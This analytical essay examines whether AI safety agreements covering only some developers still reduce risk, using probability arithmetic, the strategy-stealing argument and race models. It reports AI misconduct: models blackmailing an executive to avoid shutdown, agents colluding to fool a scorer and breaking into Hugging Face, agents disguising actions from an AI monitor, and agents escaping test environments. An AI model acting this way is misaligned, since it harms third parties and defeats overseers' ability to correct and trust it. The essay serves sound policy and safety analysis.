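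Going from ten misaligned systems to five raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100,000, and going from five to one raises it to 1 in 10. If each system is very dangerous, almost all the benefit comes from dealing with the last few.

The pattern is weaker but still present when *p* is small. If *p* is 5 per cent, aligning one system out of ten lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, while aligning the last one lowers it by 5. Each success makes the next one more valuable. This is a reason not to settle for aligning half the systems, but it also means that an agreement covering only half the developers makes it more worthwhile to pursue the rest.

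The danger also depends on how long the systems stay in use. If *p* is 5 per cent a year and five misaligned systems stay in use for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is 92 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for ten systems. Over a long enough period, both figures approach 100 per cent. Halving the number of systems mainly delays the catastrophe, raising the average time before it happens from about two and a half years to nearly four and a half. The delay is worth a lot if people use it to learn how to align the remaining systems, but much less otherwise.

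The same formula applies to mistakes of judgement. Draper mentions the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous system and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 65 per cent. With five developers, it is 41 per cent.

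### Failures with a common cause

AI systems probably don't fail independently, because developers use similar training methods and data and hire each other's researchers. If all misaligned systems had the same hidden flaw and failed in the same circumstances, ten of them would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. With *p* at 5 per cent, the risk would be 5 per cent whether ten systems were misaligned or five. That is lower than the risk with independent failures, but aligning half the systems would not reduce it.

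The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose that each system still has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but that 3 percentage points of this come from a shared flaw that would make them all fail together. The risk from ten systems is then about 21 per cent, and the risk from five is about 13 per cent. Partial alignment reduces the risk, but can't bring it below 3 per cent while any system still has the flaw.

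A 2025 experiment suggests that models from different companies do share some failures. Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave AI agents access to the email of a fictional company. Each agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the agents few other options, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced all five. But an agreement that covered only the American developers, or only the Chinese one, would not have separated the models that blackmailed the executive from those that didn't.

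An agreement can also create a common cause of failure. If every party trains its models to pass the same test and the test misses a problem, all their models may fail in the same way. Parties could reduce this danger by using several tests from different evaluators.

Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose we think *p* is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 90 per cent, because we don't know how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, ten misaligned systems carry a risk of about 10 per cent and five carry about 5 per cent. If it is hard, the risk is practically 100 per cent with either ten or five. On average, going from ten to five lowers the risk from about 55 to 52 per cent. The agreement brings a small benefit if alignment is easy and almost none if it is hard, so finding out how hard it is could be worth more than recruiting another signatory.

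### Which goals need every major power

Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge compare agreements that leave out at least one central AI power, which they call selective, with agreements that include them all, which they call global. Their "global" is much less than universal, since what matters most is that China and the United States both take part. They rate each kind of agreement for six goals:

| Goal | Selective cooperation | Global cooperation |
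|---|---|---|
| Building alliances | Very useful | Not useful |
| Preventing the spread of harmful AI | Not useful | Very useful |
| Gaining from trade | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sharing knowledge and good practice | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Promoting norms | Very useful | Very useful |
| Managing cross-border harms and collective action problems | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

They think only global agreements are useful for a seventh goal, avoiding arms races, because if one country starts to develop AI weapons, others have a reason to follow.

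Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge come close to the argument from partial success when they discuss norms. If a norm limits uses of AI that violate human rights, they count every person it covers as a "win", wherever that person lives. This is sound because the benefits add up. A Norwegian protected by law from unjust surveillance is better off even if people in other countries lack that protection.

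Their verdict on the spread of harmful AI is harder to accept. They rate selective cooperation as "not useful", but they also describe how selective arrangements support the nuclear treaty, including a group of supplier countries that controls trade in nuclear materials. If fewer suppliers will sell a dangerous tool, buyers need more time and money to get it, and some give up. The rating makes more sense for an open-weight model. Once one developer releases a model that can help build a pathogen, anyone can copy it, so other developers' restraint does little good. Whether limiting the spread of harmful AI requires a global agreement therefore depends on how people get hold of it.

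The row on cross-border harms gives a single rating to very different problems. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge's examples are the climate impact of AI's energy use and the development of models that might threaten human existence. "Somewhat useful" is a fair rating for the climate problem, because emissions add up and a few countries can usefully reduce them. It could be far too generous for the threat to human existence, which might need only one careless developer.

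Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge derive these ratings from theories of cooperation rather than data, partly because AI agreements are too new to have much of a record. They also note that the ratings leave out the difficulty of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of countries. A selective agreement can therefore be the better choice even where a global one would achieve more.

### The claim that one superintelligence is fatal

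Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think *p* is close to 100 per cent for a superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies their book, calls building one "global suicide", whichever country does it. If they are right, having fewer misaligned superintelligences hardly reduces the danger unless there are none.

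They claim that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods will fail to align it, and that people could not stop a misaligned superintelligence once it existed. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the second claim on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that a system as far beyond us as we are beyond ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine. This would probably give whoever had it a decisive advantage. The podcast's host compared this to a fight between people with guns and people with swords.

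The conclusion follows only if both parts are nearly certain. Suppose a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, but people, perhaps with the help of aligned systems, have an even chance of stopping it if it is. Then *p*, the risk of catastrophe from a single attempt to build one, is 45 per cent, and the risk from five independent attempts is 95 per cent. Someone who accepts most of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but thinks a misaligned superintelligence might be stoppable, should therefore care a great deal about how many developers try.

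The claim also concerns systems that don't exist yet. The models behind the hacking incidents of July 2026 caused no catastrophe. Harms from today's systems mostly add up, so partial alignment already reduces the total. The dispute is about whether *p* will jump once AI becomes capable enough, and whether anyone will notice in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that a treaty is hopeless without every country's signature. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a government that understood the danger would not want to race, just as North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. They think people who expect some country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some state might take that gamble. But if ten states each took it, the chance that at least one of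 them killed everyone would be about 40 per cent, so the gamble is worse than it looks to any one leader.

For states that refuse anyway, they propose monitoring and, as a last resort, military force. A ban would therefore have to cover every country but would not need every country's agreement. They also write that 80 years without superintelligence "might well be enough", which suggests that even an agreement that eventually failed could be worth having if it lasted long enough.

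### What to count

Real developers differ enormously in size, so counting companies, as in the example of ten, can mislead. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the effectiveness of coordination depends partly on whether it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. An agreement could therefore cover 95 per cent of AI by one measure but miss nearly all the activity relevant to the hazard.

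The number of models is the least informative measure. Thousands of altered versions of open-weight models are available online, and most have hardly any users. For harms that add up, such as fraud or bad medical advice, it is better to count users or the tasks they give each system. But counting users would give no weight to a model that a company runs only internally, and internal models were responsible for the hacking in July.

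Measuring computing power includes those internal models. It also helps show who can train the most capable systems and how many copies can run at once, though it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. For catastrophes that need only one system, the most important measure is how many misaligned systems are capable enough to cause one. If only three developers can build such a system and two of them join an agreement, the agreement covers at most two-thirds of the danger, even if a thousand smaller companies also sign.

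An agreement among American developers would miss some of the AI that Americans use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, large and small, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, though these don't show how much of the American market the models have. The chairs regard the adoption as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Failures could also become linked, because a flaw in one Chinese model could affect every product that uses a version of it.

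A better measure would combine how much people use each system with how often it misbehaves. Sandler calls this kind of total a weighted sum, because some contributions count for more than others. Suppose companies in an agreement handle 80 per cent of all tasks and their systems misbehave once in 10,000 tasks, while other companies handle the other 20 per cent and their systems misbehave once in 1,000. Systems outside the agreement then account for about 71 per cent of the misbehaviour. If all systems had misbehaved once in 1,000 tasks before the agreement, the agreement would still have cut the total by 72 per cent.

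Such rates are hard to obtain. Lynch and colleagues measured them in one artificial situation, and a model that often resorts to blackmail there might still book flights reliably. Disclosed incidents are even harder to compare, because companies that monitor their systems closely find more failures. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the July hacking themselves, so a ranking based on published incidents would put them below any company that had kept similar failures quiet.

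## Whether aligned systems can hold misaligned ones in check

Aligned systems may also be able to prevent harm by misaligned ones. A bank's aligned agents could spot attempted fraud by misaligned agents, and a software company could use an aligned model to repair flaws before a misaligned one exploits them. If aligned systems can contain misaligned ones, an agreement that leaves some misaligned systems in place could still make the world much safer, because each developer that joins also adds to the defence against them.

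### Copying the minority's strategy

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, set out the hopeful case in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). Suppose that people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources, such as computers, land and minerals, and misaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The argument then has four steps:

1. The misaligned AI has some best strategy for gaining influence.
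2. The people with aligned AI divide their resources into 99 parts, each as large as the misaligned AI's.
3. Each part follows the misaligned AI's strategy.
4. A hundred equal parts that follow the same strategy can expect equal results, so people keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

Step 3 depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever a misaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with the same resources can do something equivalent. The name comes from game theory, where a similar argument shows that the second player in certain games has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Christiano is concerned with "flexible influence", which is influence that is useful for many different goals, such as money and computing power. A misaligned AI and a human government would want these for very different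 purposes but could acquire them in much the same way.

The majority might even do better than 99 per cent if it cooperated to shut the misaligned systems down.

### Where the argument comes from

Christiano drew on a theorem about coalitions that Jessica Taylor had proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed prize among the players. The division can also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

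Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, and knows how the others choose their actions. Taylor proved that it can then expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For example, if 25 of 100 players are outsiders, the other 75 can form three groups of 25, each choosing its actions in the way the outsiders do. The four groups are then interchangeable, so each expects a quarter of the prize, and the majority expects three quarters.

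The three groups don't need to coordinate with each other, which is encouraging for an alliance of rival companies and governments that distrust each other. But the guarantee is weaker when the coalition can't be divided evenly into groups the size of the opposition. Sixty players facing 40 can form only one group of 40, with 20 left over, so the theorem guarantees the coalition half the prize instead of 60 per cent. In some games, even a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

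A coalition without a majority has no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number, and those who name the most popular one share the prize. If a majority agrees in secret on a random number from 1 to 1,000, it can expect at least 99.9 per cent of the prize, however cleverly the others play. If AI worked like Taylor's game, an agreement that raised the aligned share of resources from 20 to 40 per cent would still leave the aligned side without any assurance, while one that raised it from 40 to 60 would give it some. (A minority could still do well in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.)

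The majority also has to know the minority's strategy and be able to copy it, and Taylor doubted both. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. The best action also often depends on a player's circumstances. A misaligned system running inside a power company has options that an aligned system elsewhere doesn't, so knowing what it did might not help.

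### How copying can fail

Christiano listed nearly a dozen ways the assumption could fail. He didn't claim it was true, but regarded making it true as a goal for researchers.

Aligned AI may fail to hold misaligned AI in check because it is less capable. To align a system, developers may have to make it cautious or have it wait for human approval, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance an "alignment tax". The people an aligned AI serves also disagree with each other and observe laws and taboos that a misaligned AI could ignore. Many don't know what they want in the long run, which makes it hard for even a perfectly obedient AI to pursue it for them. Some might hand resources to a misaligned system because doing so seemed wise at the time.

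People are also easier to hurt than software because they need food and air. A misaligned AI could gain from a pandemic or a famine, and people could not copy that strategy without killing themselves. This is a more serious problem for the argument than an alignment tax, because Taylor's argument assumes a prize of fixed size, while a conflict with a misaligned AI could destroy most of what people value. Even if people then controlled 99 per cent of what remained, they would have lost most of what they cared about.

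The argument shows what would happen if neither aligned nor misaligned systems had an advantage. This is a useful starting point for asking how large an advantage misaligned systems might have, so critics who dismiss the assumption as too unrealistic to consider go too far.

### When attack is easier than defence

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how much such an advantage would matter. Let *s* be the share of resources that misaligned systems control, and suppose that each unit of their resources achieves as much as *a* units on the aligned side. The misaligned systems' share of influence is then:

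*as* / (*as* + 1 − *s*)

If *a* is 1, this equals *s*, which is Christiano's result. *a* is above 1 if attack is easier than defence, and below 1 if defence is easier, perhaps because aligned systems can watch misaligned ones and cut off their computing power.

| Misaligned share of resources | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
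| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A large aligned majority can keep most of the influence despite a modest disadvantage. If the alignment tax halved what aligned systems could achieve, *a* would be 2, and a misaligned minority with 1 per cent of resources would have about 2 per cent of the influence. But if *a* were 100, the same minority would have about as much influence as everyone else together.

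When misaligned systems have an advantage *a* of 10, cutting their share of resources from 50 to 25 per cent lowers their influence only from 91 to 77 per cent. Cutting their share from 10 to 1 per cent lowers their influence from 53 to 9 per cent. An agreement with few members would therefore do little to contain misaligned systems with a large advantage, although it might be a necessary step towards an agreement with many.

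Reducing *a* is an alternative to aligning more systems. If misaligned systems hold 10 per cent of resources, bringing *a* down from 10 to 1 cuts their influence from 53 to 10 per cent without any new signatories. A country can do some of this without its rivals' agreement, by securing its networks or stockpiling vaccines.

The formula divides influence between the two sides, so it suits a long contest better than a sudden disaster. If a single successful attack could end civilisation, the chance of at least one attack succeeding would matter more than either side's share of influence.

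### How large the advantage is in cyber security

Computer networks are a good place to look for evidence about *a*, because people already use AI there for both attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might change the contest and finds no single answer to which side gains. AI helps some parts of attack and defence, hinders others and leaves some unchanged.

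AI models have become better at cyberattacks very quickly since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in.

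By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder network that had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded without human help in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and had expected it to hold for much longer.

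The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. But AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the model might have passed a harder test.

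We can't work out *a* from these results, because the formula compares two sides that both use their resources, and AISI's test had an AI attacker but no defenders. We would learn more from a test in which the same model also defended the network on the same budget.

Tests on real software and hardware suggest that some targets are still safe. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" category.

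### Finding flaws and fixing them

A company can copy an attacker's strategy by paying for the same model to attack its own network, then fixing whatever the model finds. If defence required nothing more, the side with more money would have the advantage, as Christiano's argument implies.

But after a flaw is found, the software's maintainers still have to write a repair, and every user then has to install it. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it in the meantime.

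An attacker may also need only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which is enough, and the defender has a 90 per cent chance of fixing each in time. The chance that none remains is only 12 per cent. If the chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99 per cent, the chance that none remains rises to 82 per cent. A small improvement in the reliability of repairs can therefore greatly reduce the attacker's advantage.

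Defenders may get a head start because open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI regards this lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the closed models can find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. The lag was 6 to 10 months in evaluations that AISI ran in 2025 and has since fallen to four months, but the later figure predates some large jumps by closed models, which open-weight models may take longer to match. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months.

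Attackers probably have an advantage wherever repairs are slow, but we can't tell from this evidence whether *a* is 2 or 50. The evidence also covers only computers. Attackers could have a larger advantage in biology, where a few people might be able to release a pathogen that could only be stopped by vaccinating billions.

### Experiments with mixed groups of agents

The formula assumes that no system switches between being aligned and misaligned. But AI agents exchange messages and influence each other, so a misaligned minority might win over some of the majority, or the majority might restrain the minority.

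Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied a harmless version of this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired up AI agents and had each agent choose a name from a list. The agents scored points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and wasn't told it belonged to a larger group, but the whole population usually settled on one name.

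The researchers then added agents that always chose the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole population switched to their choice. The share required ranged from a few per cent of the population to more than half, depending on the underlying model and the name the population had started from. In a similar 2018 experiment with people, on which Baronchelli also worked, the tipping point was about a quarter.

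These figures do not show what share of misaligned systems could corrupt the rest. Agents in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another except to match their partners, so switching was the right choice once enough others had switched. An aligned agent should have a strong reason to refuse to join in a crime, however many others take part. By the same mechanism, a few agents that always behaved well could pull a population towards good behaviour. The models were also much weaker than today's.

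In a 2025 conference paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested something closer to sabotage by putting agents that made errors into small teams working on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell least in teams where one agent supervised the others. Letting agents challenge each other's work, or adding one to inspect their messages, also helped. This is modest evidence that honest agents can limit the damage from bad ones if people organise them well. But the faulty agents only made mistakes. They didn't try to recruit their teammates, who had nothing to gain by joining them.

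### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents recruited each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to leave messages for one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work. One became a coordinator and assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some took risks that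 would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others would learn from it.

About 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open-weight models, mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

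Most of the agents in contact with the group went along with it, even though the agents had started with no common grievance or hidden plan and nobody had deliberately made a few of them malicious. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a majority of aligned systems will restrain a few bad ones.

A change of sides like this would greatly change the formula's result. Suppose misaligned systems hold 1 per cent of resources and *a* is 10, so they have 9 per cent of the influence. If a tenth of the aligned systems then joined them, they would hold about 11 per cent of resources and 55 per cent of the influence. Whether the aligned systems stay on side could therefore matter more than how large the misaligned share was at the start.

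However, the 90 per cent figure comes from an unusual group. The agents on the board were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, and many had found it because they were already trying to cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. By agreement, the investigation also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

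The agents sometimes duplicated work and fell into conflicts, and METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to fool the scoring program by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. So a company's defences did eventually stop several hundred cooperating agents, but only after they had got in.

METR's difficulties are also a warning about using AI to watch AI. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In at least 96 transcripts, or 7 per cent, an agent had disguised what it was doing. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some cases that the investigators caught. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but it couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones.

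Other incidents make the July incident look less like a freak event. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had removed some safety filters and given the agents open internet access, so this too was far from ordinary use. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models aren't automatically safer in this respect.

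### Whether different developers' systems would fail together

All the agents in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI's. Defenders of partial alignment can reply that a world with several developers is safer, because a flaw in one company's models won't necessarily affect other companies' models.

Suppose aligned systems hold 99 per cent of resources. If they are all copies of one model and it fails, no aligned systems remain to oppose the misaligned ones. If five developers each supply a fifth of them and one developer's systems become misaligned, the misaligned share of resources rises to only about 21 per cent. If attackers have no advantage (*a* = 1), aligned systems then keep about 79 per cent of the influence. If *a* is 10, however, the misaligned side has 72 per cent. Diversity therefore protects well against one developer's failure only if attackers don't have a large advantage.

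The failures may not be independent either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, models from five developers misbehaved at similar rates. Agents trained in similar ways to finish hard tasks seem to develop some of the same bad habits.

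Sharing a bad habit is still different from working together. Agents from two companies might both cheat on an impossible task, but neither would gain much from helping the other, and one might report the other if its developer had trained it to. The agents in July were inclined to help their peers, but METR's findings don't show whether they would have treated an agent from Google or Anthropic as a peer, or whether that agent would have wanted to help them. Developers could find out by simulating the same situation with agents from several companies and seeing how many join in.

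## How restraint by some countries changes what the others do

An agreement that covers only some developers may change how the rest behave. If the careful developers slow down, the careless ones might hire their researchers, win over their customers or overtake them, and the world could end up in more danger than if nobody had signed. This objection goes further than saying that a partial agreement would be futile or would put its signatories at a disadvantage. If it is true, even a government that cared only about humanity's safety would have a reason not to sign.

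### The theory of second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated this worry in general form in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They showed that when an ideal outcome depends on several conditions and one of them fails, meeting the others can take the world further from the ideal.

Suppose one company owns every factory on a river. It charges higher prices and sells less than several competing companies would. It also pollutes the river. Ideally there would be competition and no pollution. But if nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because the new competitors would cut prices, sell more and pollute more.

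In the AI version, every developer would ideally take the time to make its systems safe. If Chinese developers won't, it may not help for American developers to do so. American developers' haste is dangerous, but it may also keep less careful developers out of the lead.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that even if restraint by everyone would be best, we can't conclude that restraint by more developers is better without looking at how the developers affect each other. It doesn't show that partial agreements do harm or that careful developers should give up. The best policy still available to them is usually a compromise, such as slowing down by less than they would if everyone slowed down together.

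### Leakage and lower prices

Leakage, which the Montreal Protocol's negotiators feared, could also happen in AI. Suppose a coalition gives up 100 units of risky research and 20 of them move to countries outside it. The world then does 80 fewer units, and the total danger falls unless the research that moved becomes more than five times as dangerous as it was at home. If half the research moved, it would only have to become twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit. That is easier to imagine if the research moves from a closely monitored laboratory to an unmonitored one.

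Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers come to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more computing power. A rule that cut the computing power available for experiments would weaken one of those attractions. According to a page from Fudan University in Shanghai, the net inflow of AI talent to the United States has already fallen about 89 per cent from its 2017 peak, though no slowdown in AI development caused that fall.

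Hardware is harder to replace. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Some chips reach China illegally, and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. But a researcher who left an American laboratory for a Chinese one would probably still have far less computing power, so much of the research that a coalition gave up might not happen anywhere.

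Customers can switch faster than either. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less for their best products than foreign competitors do. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. If safety rules made American models more expensive or slower to reach the market, more customers would choose Chinese ones.

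Customers switching to companies outside the agreement would harm safety overall only if many switched. Suppose companies in the agreement handle 80 per cent of all tasks, and the agreement cuts their systems' misbehaviour from 5 in every 10,000 tasks to 1. Systems outside it misbehave in 10 of every 10,000. The average across all systems was 6 before the agreement, and it stays below 6 unless the members' share of tasks falls below 44 per cent, which would mean losing nearly half their business.

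### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential formal model of an AI race, and one of the simplest. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

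A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, it doesn't cut safety at all. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a higher *µ*, because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners.

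Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. With *µ* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
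| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is and takes more risks if the gap is small. This weakens the case for governments being more open with each other about AI, though the harm comes specifically from information about capability. A treaty's inspectors would mostly check safety, and a country that knows its rival is being careful could take fewer risks itself.

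We can use Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions to work out what happens if only some teams promise complete safety, a case they don't consider. In this example, there are five teams with no knowledge of capabilities, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and the teams that haven't made the promise know which ones have and believe them.

| Teams that promise complete safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
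| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 0% |

Partial restraint never backfires in this example. A team that promises complete safety threatens the others much less, so they have less reason to cut corners. The fourth promise achieves far more than the first, which achieves little, much as with the misaligned systems counted earlier. But each team that promised would still do better by secretly cutting corners, so others must be able to check that the promises are kept.

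Sceptics would reject the assumption behind this result, that all the teams would be equally careful if nobody pressed them. Suppose that an American system would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster and a Chinese one 50 per cent, and that the American developers have an 80 per cent chance of winning. The overall risk is 18 per cent. Slowing down might halve the risk from the American system to 5 per cent, but if it also cut the Americans' chance of winning to 40 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 32 per cent. In this example, slowing down makes the world safer only if the Americans keep more than about a 71 per cent chance of winning.

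Restraint can also do harm in later models, though for different reasons. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled developers who imitate whichever strategy is doing best. They found that regulation helps only under some conditions. When the risk of an accident is low enough, forcing everyone to be careful harms society more by delaying benefits than it helps by preventing accidents.

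The most detailed recent estimates come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". The paper gives illustrative figures for what would happen if the United States slowed down by itself. At full speed, AI would go from automating all programming to beating top experts at almost everything in a year and a half, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. American rules that limited each company's risk could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent without any treaty, while keeping the country ahead of China. The limit would be roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, which adds up to 40 per cent in about 17 months. These figures rest on judgement more than on data.

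### What a seven-month lead can buy

A coalition's lead mainly determines how long it can slow down before a rival catches up. Suppose the coalition is seven months ahead and slows to half speed, while its rival continues as before. After 14 months, the rival has made 14 months of progress and the coalition has made seven, so the rival has caught up. The coalition has spent 14 months on work that would otherwise have taken seven, which gives it seven extra months for safety research.

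The coalition would gain the same seven months at any other reduced speed. If it stopped completely, the rival would catch up after seven months. If it slowed to three-quarters speed, the rival would need 28 months, but the coalition would make 21 months of progress in that time, so it would still gain only seven. A coalition might still prefer to save the extra time for the most dangerous stage of development, when its models are more capable and it can learn more from studying them.

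The calculation changes if the rival's progress depends on the coalition's. *America First* points out that people often hold two conflicting beliefs: that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. They can copy partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy.

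Let *d* be the share of the rival's progress that comes from following the leader. The time gained is the lead divided by 1 − *d*. If *d* is a half, a seven-month lead gives 14 months. If *d* is 1, the rival never catches up, and the United States could slow progress worldwide by itself.

Nobody knows the value of *d*. *America First* calls its argument speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from American models. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If the lead is six months, this implies that *d* is about a half. A rival might also depend less on copying once it had to make progress on its own.

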